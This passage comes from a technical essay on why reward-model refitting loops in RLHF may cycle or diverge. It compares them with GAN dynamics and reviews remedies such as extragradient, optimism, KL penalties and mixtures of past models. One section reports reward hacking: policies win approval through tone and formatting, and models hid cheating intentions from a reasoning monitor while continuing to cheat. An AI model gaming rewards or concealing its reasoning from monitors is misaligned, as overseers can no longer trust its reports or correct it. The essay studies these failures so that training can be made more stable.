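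When each round uses a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues need a stricter condition for complete retraining, ρ below 1/2, and guarantee only that the model gets close to the stable point. The sample size their theorem requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so a realistic number of human comparisons would fall far short of it.

### Reasons GAN results may overstate the danger

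A reward model's target changes little between rounds, so refitting mostly changes the scores it had wrong, whereas a discriminator has to change its output wherever the generator's distribution moves. This may partly explain why the reward model that Hong and colleagues updated after every policy step stayed accurate, although their automatic checker also made the labels unusually reliable.

A refit loop also differs from the simplest GANs in having a KL penalty, which damps the policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds a KL penalty to a game between a simulator and a critic. The paper argues that the game avoids the instability of the Dirac-GAN because it has a single equilibrium and a convex-concave structure (each player's own problem is convex). But the xy game has both properties and still circles. The penalty helps because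 it adds curvature, so its strength matters. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0001, which damps the policy very little.

Developers also run few rounds, which protects only against mild instability. A drift that grows by a factor of 1.2 per round is about 2.5 times larger after five rounds, but one that grows by a factor of 4 is about 1,000 times larger. Developers could stop at the best round if they had a reliable measure of quality.

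Even a game with a true discriminator can work on text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a student language model against a discriminator that tells its answers from those of a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. They describe the discriminator as a reward model that evolves with the student and gives stable feedback, and report that a 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher on an automatic evaluation. Results with other kinds of output are mixed. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses a discriminator to keep a music model's output close to real music, and reports that updating the discriminator throughout training kept changing the reward and destabilised optimisation.

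### Reasons they may understate it

A generator's images usually change gradually as its weights change, whereas a policy's answers can change abruptly when two answers score almost the same. In the linear model, such an abrupt change corresponds to a much larger d. With a = b = 1 and c = 2, raising d from 2 to 20 lowers the largest safe step from 0.4 to about 0.05. Step sizes that work for a GAN might therefore be far too large for a strongly optimised policy.

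Human judges can also make errors that favour the changes the policy is making, whereas the labels in GAN training are always right, because a generated image counts as generated however convincing it is. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that a policy can win human approval by amplifying features such as an authoritative tone and certain kinds of formatting, without improving its answers. They argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is an interpretation of other research, not a measurement of refit loops, but one experiment in the survey shows how it could happen. Baker and colleagues monitored models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. When training also penalised what the monitor caught, the models learned to keep their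 intentions out of the reasoning while continuing to cheat.

GAN experiments give no evidence about how often fooled judges reinforce an exploit, because GAN labels don't come from judges who can be fooled. Reinforcing an exploit is also harder to fix than overcorrecting for it, so the GAN comparison is less useful for what is probably the more serious failure.

The policy can also find exploits far from any labelled data while the reward model stays fixed. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens in a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward model scores the generator's internal representation of a video before it becomes pixels. With a fixed reward model and no other restraint, videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. With extra training on real videos as a restraint, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000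 steps, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28.

Su and colleagues attribute the speed partly to continuous outputs, because slight changes to individual channels can raise the reward, whereas a language model has to change whole tokens. Continuous outputs may therefore make the data shift more smoothly and make exploits easier to find. Their reward model also passes gradients directly to the generator, unlike in a standard refit loop.

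The method takes ten reward-model steps before each generator step. A reward model that learns only to rank real videos above generated ones measures how real a video looks, not how good it is, so the method also trains it to rank good real videos above poor ones. Even with this objective, the motion score in one run fell from 84 at step 350 to 17 at step 450. With a learning rate 2.5 times lower, it fell from 90 at step 300 to 19 at step 750. Slower training postponed the collapse, as it would under reinforcement, though two learning rates can't rule out that training would have settled at an even lower one. Fooled judges can't be the cause, because the training labels always rank real videos above generated ones.

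Training stayed healthy when Su and colleagues had the generator match the score of a paired real video instead of a fixed target, and added a term to keep its internal features close to that video's. At step 600, the motion score was 87, and the average of six quality measures was 84.1, up from 81.4 for the original generator, although the image quality score fell from 67.9 to 64.4. This is only limited evidence of lasting stability, since the slower of the two failed runs still had a motion score of 78 at step 400. A policy that learns from human preferences usually has no paired example of a good answer to stay close to, only a KL penalty that pulls it toward the starting model.

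## Remedies that change how each side updates

GAN researchers can stop two networks from cycling by damping one, using lookahead updates for both, slowing one down, or shortening every step. These methods reduce overshoot, so they might help a refit loop in which each round overcorrects the policy's drift. They don't change the labels, so they can't fix a loop in which labellers prefer the exploit.

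### Slope penalties

The Dirac-GAN circles because nothing moves the discriminator's slope ψ back to zero once the generator has reached the data. A penalty of (g/2)ψ² on the slope, where g is the penalty's strength, supplies the missing pull. Mescheder and colleagues show that the eigenvalues at the equilibrium, which were ±f′(0)i, become

−g/2 ± √(g²/4 − f′(0)²).

The real part is negative for every positive g, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. For the original GAN objective, f′(0) is 1/2. With g = 0.2, the distance from equilibrium shrinks to about 28% of its value on each lap, and simultaneous steps converge for any step size below 0.8. With g = 1, the rotation disappears and the players approach the equilibrium at a rate of 0.5, the fastest for any g. A stronger penalty slows them again, to a rate of 0.06 at g = 4, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator only a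 small gradient.

This penalty is zero-centred, meaning that it pulls the slope towards zero. A popular penalty for Wasserstein GANs instead pulls the slope towards a positive target, usually 1, which is wrong at an equilibrium where the discriminator is flat. Mescheder and colleagues compare which methods converge when training starts close enough to the equilibrium:

| Method | Real and generated data spread over the whole space | Data may lie on a lower-dimensional surface |
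|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Converges | Can fail |
| Wasserstein GAN | Can fail | Can fail |
| Wasserstein GAN with a slope penalty not centred on zero | Can fail | Can fail |
| DRAGAN, another slope penalty not centred on zero | Converges | Can fail |
| Gaussian noise added to the samples | Converges | Converges |
| Consensus optimisation, which adds the size of the gradient to the objective | Converges | Converges |
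| Zero-centred slope penalty on real data, generated data or both | Converges | Converges |

Mescheder and colleagues' proof for the zero-centred penalties assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator is zero everywhere near the data at equilibrium. The table also doesn't reliably predict practical performance, since they acknowledge that the Wasserstein penalty has worked well on real images. Their own penalty, applied to real data only, gave stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on faces at 1024×1024 pixels, where unregularised training soon collapsed. But Huang and colleagues later found that this penalty alone didn't prevent early divergence, and in BigGAN it considerably reduced image quality.

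A slope is hard to define for text because a sentence changes by at least one token, while an image can change by a tiny amount. Developers could penalise the reward model's slope with respect to embeddings, the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the network. However, most points between two tokens' vectors correspond to no text, so a flat slope there guarantees little about real answers.

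Requiring scores to vary smoothly with meaning is a closer match. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces failures in self-play preference training to scorers that are overconfident in preferring one answer over another with practically the same meaning. It calibrates the preferences by meaning so that similar answers should come out nearly tied, which resembles a slope limit. The resulting model won 52% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction following, but a win rate doesn't show whether the training dynamics had stopped cycling.

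*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to the policy, penalising the size of the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. This favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely change the expected reward. The penalty doesn't directly limit how far the policy's outputs move when the reward model changes, which is what the sensitivity bound concerns.

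The ideal discriminator is flat, so a slope penalty is zero at a GAN's equilibrium, whereas a reward model has to score good answers above bad ones. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, which makes the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score difference 0.85. A penalty of (g/2) times the squared difference, with g = 0.2, lowers the fitted difference to about 0.45, which predicts a preference of only 61%. The penalty would therefore stabilise the loop at a different point, with a reward model that understates real differences in quality. Slope penalties may still be useful as ordinary regularisation for reward models, but the GAN convergence proof doesn't transfer.

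### Extragradient, optimism and negative momentum

Extragradient, in which both players move from their original point using the gradients at a trial point, leaves the payoffs alone. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, trace the method to Korpelevich's work in 1976 and apply it to the xy game. A step of size h replaces x with x − h(y + hx) and y with y + h(x − hy). The extra terms, −h²x and −h²y, pull both numbers towards zero, and the squared distance from equilibrium is multiplied by

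1 − h² + h⁴.

With step size h = 0.1, extragradient reduces the distance from equilibrium to about 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps, whereas simultaneous steps increase it. Extragradient converges in this game for every h below 1.

The analysis by Grimmer and colleagues explains this pull. If b measures how strongly the players affect each other, extragradient adds damping of about hb²/2 per unit of time, and simultaneous steps remove the same amount. With b = 1 and h = 0.1, that is 0.05 per unit of time. A hundred steps cover 10 units, so the distance to the equilibrium changes by a factor of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 with extragradient and e^(0.5) ≈ 1.65 with simultaneous steps. The added damping is proportional to the step size, so when steps are small, an outward push in the game itself can outweigh it. This is consistent with the examples from Letcher and from Hsieh and colleagues in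 which extragradient fails.

Extragradient needs two gradients per update. Optimistic steps need only one, because they reuse the previous gradient:

new x = x − 2h × (current gradient) + h × (previous gradient).

In the xy game with h = 0.1, this method also leaves about 0.61 of the distance after 100 steps, but it stops converging at a step size of about 0.58. In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proved that its last iterate converges in bilinear games, which, like xy, are linear in each player's choice. They also used it to train a Wasserstein GAN that generates DNA sequences, which, like text, consist of discrete symbols.

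Gidel and colleagues tested both ideas on CIFAR-10 by building them into Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The table shows the best Inception Scores, averaged over five runs.

| Update rule | Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights | Wasserstein GAN with slope penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 6.05 | 7.51 |
| Alternating Adam, five discriminator steps | 5.45 | 7.57 |
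| Adam with extragradient | 6.38 | 7.90 |
| Adam reusing the past gradient | 5.98 | 7.84 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 |

All three look-ahead rules helped the larger network, which had a slope penalty. In the other GAN, only full extragradient beat simultaneous Adam. The gains were about 5%, so looking ahead improves GAN training, but we can't tell from the scores whether it worked by reducing rotation.

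The proofs assume the game is monotone, the two-player version of convexity. If F collects both players' gradients, this means that (F(u) − F(v)) · (u − v) is never negative for any points u and v. Gidel and colleagues note that GANs built from neural networks generally violate this assumption.

Noise can also prevent convergence. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) constructs a simple game in which extragradient converges with exact gradients but diverges when it estimates them from random samples. In *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019), Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues fixed this with a different sampling rule. They found that their version could train GANs in fewer passes through the data, though the extra computation in each step reduced the advantage. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) uses a larger trial step and a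 smaller actual update, and proves that this converges at a rate of 1/t in bilinear games, even with noise. A refit loop would need a fix of this kind, since human labels are noisy.

Settling is not the same as finding a solution, either. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, prove that for small steps every point that is stable under gradient descent-ascent is also stable under optimistic steps, but not the reverse. Some of these points aren't solutions. For example, in

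f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy,

gradient play converges to (0, 0), although the x player, who wants a low f, could gain by moving away in either direction. Optimism enlarges the set of places where training can stop, including bad ones.

An extragradient refit loop would train a trial policy, label its answers, refit the reward model, and then train the real policy from its earlier state against the refitted model. This needs an extra set of labels per round. An optimistic version would avoid the extra labels by training the policy on twice the newest reward model's score minus the previous model's score, so if an answer's score had just fallen, it would fall further. Gauthier and colleagues' steering correction, in the version estimated from the last update, works in much the same way and gave a small gain.

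Extragradient and optimism both depend on short steps. In the linear refit model, extragradient raises the largest safe step from 0.4 to about 0.65, but combining optimism with complete refits makes the drift grow by a factor of about 8.5 per round instead of 4. Both methods are therefore promising for a loop that interleaves small updates, but possibly harmful for one that trains each side to completion.

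Negative momentum can also damp cycling, by subtracting part of the previous step from the current one instead of adding it as ordinary momentum does. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, prove that alternating updates with negative momentum converge in a simple adversarial game, and report the same for GANs with the original zero-sum objective. In the xy game with h = 0.1, subtracting half of the previous step leaves about 0.86 of the initial distance to the equilibrium after 100 alternating steps, which is slower than extragradient. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) generalises the method, proves convergence in the Dirac-GAN, and reports better Inception Scores for a BigGAN on CIFAR-10.

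### Preference games between two policies

Since 2025, researchers have applied these methods to language models, but in a different game from the refit loop. If 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, no single score per answer can represent these preferences. Nash learning from human feedback drops the score and has two policies compete to produce the answer people prefer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that, with a KL penalty on both sides, this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the two policies are identical.

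Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use that symmetry to run extragradient with a single policy. Let θ hold the logarithms of the answers' probabilities, up to a constant, let P be the table of preference probabilities, and let λ be the weight of the KL penalty. The trial step is

θ′ = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλ(θ_ref + Pπ/λ),

where η is the learning rate and θ_ref describes the starting model. The real step starts again from θ but uses the trial policy π′ in place of π. With exact updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ per step, from any starting point.

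The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the KL weight λ. With m possible answers, the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(λ + 2m + 1). For ten answers, a guaranteed tenfold improvement takes about 50 updates with λ = 1 but about 4,800 with λ = 0.01. A smaller λ brings the equilibrium closer to that of the game without a penalty but also amplifies label noise, which adds a fixed error proportional to 1/λ. A language model has astronomically many possible answers, so these rates are of little use for predicting real training.

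In the experiments, one fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the policy, and another supplied the training preferences and judged the results. After training, EGPO's two best saved models beat the starting model in about 77% of comparisons, compared with about 72% for mirror descent, a similar method without the trial step. EGPO won only 51–53% of comparisons against its closest rival. Because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, these figures measure how well each method optimises for that judge, not whether people would like the answers. In small simulations, the trial step helped most when λ was 0.01, and plain mirror descent did about as well when the penalty was stronger.

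Other results point the same way:

- *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) obtains a better bound with optimistic steps, but warns that the last policy may not converge without KL terms in the game.
- Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that it does converge without them, after an initial phase, if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. That is implausible for text, where most possible answers are nonsense.
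- *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses optimistic steps in a four-player game that allows for errors in the preferences. Each step multiplies by the full preference table, so its cost grows with the square of the number of answers, and moving to a language model means replacing the table with sampled pairs.

In all these games the preferences stay fixed while the policy learns. Fixed preferences give the game the linear structure that extragradient needs, but they also remove the source of instability in a refit loop, where the reward model keeps changing. The results are good evidence that looking ahead helps a policy converge when preferences are fixed, but they don't test whether it stabilizes a policy and a reward model that train on each other.

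### Different speeds for the two sides

If the discriminator learns much faster than the generator, it stays close to its best response, and the generator in effect follows a single, slowly changing loss. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves that training then converges to a local equilibrium, provided both learning rates shrink over time and the generator's shrinks faster. If both learn at the same speed, the theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

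The proof assumes that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a point that moves by at most a constant multiple of any change in the generator. This is a continuity condition like the sensitivity bound, but it applies to the scorer. The Dirac-GAN violates it, because its discriminator has no best slope unless the generator is already on the data. Mescheder and colleagues found that unequal speeds didn't help there. If the generator moves at speed p and the discriminator at speed q, the eigenvalues are ±f′(0)√(pq)i. Because their real part is still zero, changing the speeds only stretches the circle into an ellipse and changes how long a lap takes. Mescheder and colleagues think a two-speed rule might work for Wasserstein GANs, however.

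Separate learning rates improved results on four image datasets and on text from the One Billion Word Benchmark. But Heusel and colleagues chose the rates by experiment, and they note that even a generator with the higher rate might disturb the discriminator little enough for it to converge. The gains are therefore better evidence for tuning the two rates separately than for the theory. In BigGAN, slowing the generator delayed collapse but also stopped the images from improving.

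A standard refit loop makes the wrong player fast. The policy trains at length against a frozen reward model, and its best response can jump after a slight change in the scores. If the policy moved slowly and developers refit the reward model after each small move, those jumps would matter much less. The loop would instead need the best-fitting reward model to change smoothly with the policy. Regularisation makes that more plausible, because the minimum of a well-curved loss moves only a little when the data change a little. Large neural networks could still jump between different minima from one refit to the next.

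This remedy suits a reward model better than it suits the Dirac-GAN, but it is expensive because developers would need fresh labels after every small policy update. Hong and colleagues avoided that expense with an automatic checker, but most human preferences can't be checked automatically.

### Shorter steps and KL penalties

Developers can also keep the usual order of a refit loop but take shorter steps in each round, by stopping policy training early, moving the reward model only part of the way to its new best fit, or strengthening the KL penalty. Shorter steps let a loop that already has some damping converge, as in the linear refit model, but they can't create damping where there is none, as in the xy game.

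The effect of a KL penalty depends on the policy it is measured from. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual penalty as a guard against straying far from the initial policy. This form adds damping and moves the stable point towards the initial policy. A penalty measured from the previous round's policy only shortens each step, so the policy can drift any distance over many rounds. Wolf and colleagues used this kind of penalty and their carried-over policies collapsed, although their penalty was also very weak.

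Research on preference games supports limiting how far each update moves the policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains image generators, warns that fully optimising against the current policy can be unstable because the new policy may end up far from the old one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) states that, as far as its authors know, fast convergence of the last policy for general preferences requires a KL term tying each policy to the one before. The paper's algorithm includes such a term and sets the term's strength through a step size matched to the preferences.

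We can estimate what a stronger penalty costs. Suppose the reward model's scores for the initial policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward then raises the average score by s²/λ, at a KL divergence of s²/(2λ²), so

gain = s√(2 × KL).

A policy at 8 nats gains four standard deviations, and one at 2 nats gains two. Doubling λ halves both the gain and how strongly the policy's log-odds react to a change in the scores, so stability and reward trade off one for one in this simple case. The loss in true quality is smaller wherever the extra score came from overoptimisation. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, for example, a penalty that stopped the policy just before quality collapsed would not have reduced quality.

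Smaller reward updates require more rounds. Chen and colleagues' trust-region method limits each reward update for simulated robots. They also describe an earlier method that takes smaller reward steps when the planned run is longer. That earlier method converges if the policy is exactly optimal at each step, but it doesn't guarantee that every update makes progress. When the reward model is learned from human preferences, each extra round also needs new labels.

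### How much each remedy depends on a nearby equilibrium

Developers of a refit loop seldom know whether an equilibrium is near, or whether a good one exists, so a guarantee that holds only near an equilibrium is of limited use to them. The table orders the remedies by how much they depend on being near an equilibrium, from least to most.

| Remedy | Where its guarantee holds | Main obstacle in a refit loop |
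|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty, shorter rounds | A strong enough penalty limits movement from any start | Lower reward, or more rounds of labels |
| Extragradient, optimism | From any start in bilinear games, for suitable steps; otherwise mostly near a stable point | Rounds are too long, and the game isn't bilinear |
| Different speeds | Inside the region where each side settles | Fresh labels after every small policy update |
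| Slope penalties | Only near an equilibrium with a flat scorer | A useful reward model isn't flat |

The order is almost the reverse of the practical record in GANs, where slope penalties have done the most to make training reliable, including far from equilibrium. The evidence for this comes from experiments with images, not from the proofs, so only experiments on reward models would justify moving slope penalties up the list. A stronger KL penalty is the easiest remedy to try because developers only have to change one number that they already set.

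## Remedies that keep past opponents and past data

One way to reduce cycling is to take smaller or better-directed steps. Another is to refit the reward model on all comparisons collected so far, or to train the policy against old reward models as well as the newest one.

The forecasting example with a cut-off shows how much this can change. The outcome there is 0 if the forecast exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and refitting on the newest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Suppose the forecaster instead fits all outcomes so far. With squared error, the best fit is their average, so a start at 1 gives:

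| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the forecast is 1/2 in every odd round and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in every even round t, so it approaches 1/2. The loss per round approaches 1/4, the lowest any forecast can achieve, compared with 1 in the cycle. But the outcomes still alternate because no stable point exists, and a forecaster who went back to using only the newest outcome would restart the cycle.

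Keeping the data works here because the refit after round t then moves the forecast only 1/t of the way to the newest outcome.

The same thing happens in the linear model of refitting, where complete refits on the newest data made the policy's drift towards an exploit four times as large each round. If the reward model instead fits the average drift over all rounds, the results are:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
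|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct the exploit, newest data | 1 | −4 | 16 | −64 | 256 | −1,024 |
| Labels correct the exploit, all data | 1 | −4 | 6 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Labels reward the exploit, newest data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Labels reward the exploit, all data | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 56 |

Old data therefore cure overcorrection in this model, after a few large swings. They only slow reinforcement, from exponential growth to growth with the cube of the number of rounds. (The drift reaches exactly 0 because the constants are whole numbers. With other constants it would shrink gradually.)

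### Why a mixture of past models is stable

Farina and Perdomo prove a general result behind the forecasting example. It concerns mixtures of models, where a developer stores several models and draws one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable to within a gap g if no single replacement model would have an average loss more than g lower on the data that result from using the mixture. When g is small, the developer has almost nothing to gain from retraining.

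The theorem is about no-regret algorithms, which pick a model θₜ in each round and then receive a loss function ℓₜ. Over T rounds, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most R, where R grows more slowly than T. This bound must hold even if an opponent chooses each loss function after seeing the model.

The argument has four steps.

1. Deploy θₜ, draw a data point zₜ from the distribution it induces, and let ℓₜ(θ) be the loss of θ on zₜ. The environment is now the opponent. It reacts to each model, which the no-regret guarantee allows.
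2. The models' average loss on the data points they met is therefore at most R/T above that of any fixed model.
3. Those data points were random draws. But the algorithm chose θₜ before the draw, so the luck in each round averages zero given everything that came before, and in expectation the same bound holds for the true distributions.
4. The average over rounds is exactly the expected loss of the mixture that gives each of the T models equal weight. The mixture is therefore stable to within R/T.

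The argument doesn't use a sensitivity bound, so its guarantee stays the same even if the distribution map jumps, as it does at a cut-off. It also avoids the hardness of finding a single stable model because it doesn't require one.

The type of loss determines how quickly the gap shrinks. In the table, G is the largest size of the loss gradient, M is the largest distance between two allowed models, and d is the number of parameters.

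| Algorithm | Loss | Guaranteed gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on all data so far | Strongly convex, with curvature γ | G²(log T + 1) / (2γT) |
| One gradient step per round, with shrinking steps | Convex | 3GM / (2√T) |
| Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Curved along its own gradient by an amount α, like log loss | 2(1/α + GM) d log T / T |

For the forecasting example, G and γ are both 2, so the first bound is (log T + 1)/T. After four rounds, as many as Wolf and colleagues ran, it guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.60, in a problem where the loss never exceeds 1. After eight rounds the bound is 0.38, and the actual gap is 0.24. After 100 rounds the bound is 0.056. The theorem therefore guarantees little to a developer who refits five times.

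How the models are produced matters as much as mixing them. If the forecaster refits on only the newest outcome and then mixes the resulting forecasts, the gap stays at 3/4 however long the loop runs, because refitting on only the newest data is not a no-regret algorithm.

Refitting on all past data does not stop the cycling either, unless the loss is curved. In the earlier loop with a linear loss, the outcome is proportional to the model θ, and the best replacement is always at an end of the interval from −1 to 1. If the loop starts from 0.5 and fits all past data, the models are 0.5, −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, because the sum of past outcomes changes sign every round. Gradient steps of the size in the table do reach the stable point at 0.

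### Convex losses, and stable mixtures that are bad

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives a shorter argument that stable mixtures exist, which also explains the role of convexity. Suppose a critic names a better model. If the developer knew the critic's choice in advance, they could match it exactly by deploying the same model. When losses are convex, a minimax theorem implies that the developer can choose a mixture first and still almost match whatever the critic names.

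Without convexity the swap can fail. The paper proves that with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², every mixture can have a gap of at least 1/4. This loss is lower when the forecast θ is farther from the outcome z. If forecasts lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome always equals the forecast, every model has loss 1 on its own data. Switching to a forecast of 0 would lower the loss by the average of θ² over the mixture, and switching to 1 would lower it by the average of (1 − θ)². These averages sum to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.

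A neural reward model's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though real networks may still behave well. The theorem does cover a reward model that trains only its final layer on fixed features, as in the language-model test by Gauthier and colleagues. The Bradley-Terry loss is then a log loss on the difference between two answers' features. This loss is convex in the trained weights, and a small penalty on them makes it strongly convex. However, the theorem compares the model only with other final layers on the same features. If those features can't separate good answers from padded ones, refitting the final layer won't separate them either.

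The same paper proves that a single model, with the average of the mixture's parameters, is itself stable if ρ is at most 1 and the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition. This extends the classic guarantee to ρ = 1, but a refit loop with a strong optimiser probably has ρ well above 1. When high precision matters, the paper's algorithm also needs far fewer deployments, roughly d log(1/g) for a gap of g. With d at 70 million, the size of Wolf and colleagues' smaller reward models, this would still mean hundreds of millions of refits, so the slower bounds that don't depend on d are the relevant ones.

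The proven gains are small when only the final model is judged. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies retraining on weighted combinations of past data sets. Under assumptions close to those of Mofakhami and colleagues, who measure the shift in the data by the χ² divergence, fitting the average of the last two data sets raises the threshold for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. The paper also proves convergence for longer windows, but a window of two gives the best threshold so far. Under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, it shows that no combination of past data can guarantee that the error shrinks by a factor better than ρ/2 per round.

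These are worst cases over every kind of feedback, including the reinforcing kind that old data can't fix. The improvement was larger in Khorsandi and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, where rejected applicants change their details. Using two data sets instead of one nearly halved the change in a model's loss after deployment, and longer windows reduced it further, with diminishing returns. They also prove that the loop has the same stable points whichever window it uses.

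That doesn't help if the stable points are bad. Farina and Perdomo cite cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss on its own data. In a refit loop, even a stable point with low loss can be bad, because the loss measures how well the reward model predicts judgements, not how good the answers are. Suppose labels reward padding, as in the last row of the table of drifts, and answers can't grow beyond a drift of 10. The loop then stops at 10, with every answer padded, and refitting changes nothing because the reward model already predicts the labels as well as it can.

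### Old models and old samples in GANs

Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, apply fictitious play to GANs. They start with a coin that shows 1 a quarter of the time, and train each network in turn to its best response to the other. If the generator outputs only 0, the best discriminator gives 1 a score of 1 and gives 0 a score of 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43, so the generator switches to outputting only 1. The best discriminator then gives 0 a score of 1 and gives 1 a score of 0.2, so the generator switches back, and the cycle continues.

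Ge and colleagues store past generators and past discriminators in two queues. The discriminator trains against the average output of the stored generators, and the generator trains against the average objective over the stored discriminators. In the coin example, each new generator still outputs only one value, but the average over all the generators converges to outputting 1 a quarter of the time. They prove the same kind of convergence for GANs in general, assuming the networks are flexible enough to reach their best responses.

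They also prove that a single discriminator converges to the ideal one, which can't tell real from generated samples, so there is no need to keep a mixture of discriminators. The generator, however, converges only as a mixture. If this carried over to a refit loop, the result would be one settled reward model and a stock of policies, each of which might give a narrow set of answers.

In their version of the xy game, both numbers lie between −10 and 10. Under fictitious play, both players choose only 10 or −10, in proportions that approach half and half. Those proportions converge to an equilibrium in mixed strategies even though the players keep switching between the two numbers. Neither player comes near 0, the other equilibrium, unless play starts there.

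Storing whole networks takes a lot of memory, so GAN researchers found substitutes that need less. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a network to make computer-rendered images look real. When their discriminator saw only the latest images, it forgot older flaws, and the other network could bring them back. They therefore kept a buffer of past generated images and drew half of each batch of generated images from it. This is the closest GAN equivalent of keeping old comparisons, because it stores samples instead of old networks.

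*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) instead adds a penalty on the distance between a network's current parameters and the average of its past ones. With this penalty, training reached the equilibrium in small games where plain gradient steps kept orbiting it. The xy game shows why this can work, since a circling player's average lies near the equilibrium at the centre of the circle, and the penalty pulls the player towards that average. But the average moves slowly, so too strong a pull holds the players near where they have already been. With a pull of strength k, the distance from equilibrium eventually falls with time t like t^(−1/(1 + k²)), so at k = 3 the elapsed time must grow about a thousandfold for the distance to halve.

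### Aggregated data and populations of opponents

Refitting on all past data also has a longer history in imitation learning. A program that learns to drive by copying an expert sees only the situations the expert gets into. Its own small errors then take it into situations where it has no examples to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed dataset aggregation, or DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The current program drives, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the program retrains on those labels together with all earlier ones.

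Their guarantee relies on the same link to no-regret learning that Farina and Perdomo use. It implies that if the average loss over all rounds is low, at least one round's program has a low loss on the situations it produces, so the developer can test every round's program and keep the best. The same holds for reward models, although a low loss there means only that the reward model predicts the judgements well. DAgger also depends on the expert being right in whatever situation the program reaches, and a labeller who reads answers from a strongly optimised policy may be wrong.

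Researchers who train game-playing agents keep populations of opponents. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, policy-space response oracles. In each round, the method plays every stored strategy against every stored opponent, uses the table of results to choose a mixture of opponents, trains a new best response to that mixture, and adds it to the population. This is fictitious play if the mixture gives every stored opponent equal weight, and ordinary alternation if it contains only the newest.

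*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program trained in a league of this kind. Its main agents played against past versions of every agent, more often against those that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, and the researchers periodically reset them to the network that had learned from human games. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

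Developers usually train one policy per round and label its answers. A refit loop could use exploiters too, by training several policies with different random seeds or KL penalties, which would expose more of the reward model's errors before the refit. The labelling budget would then have to cover more kinds of answers, and developers would never release most of the policies.

### Retained comparisons, old reward models and restarts

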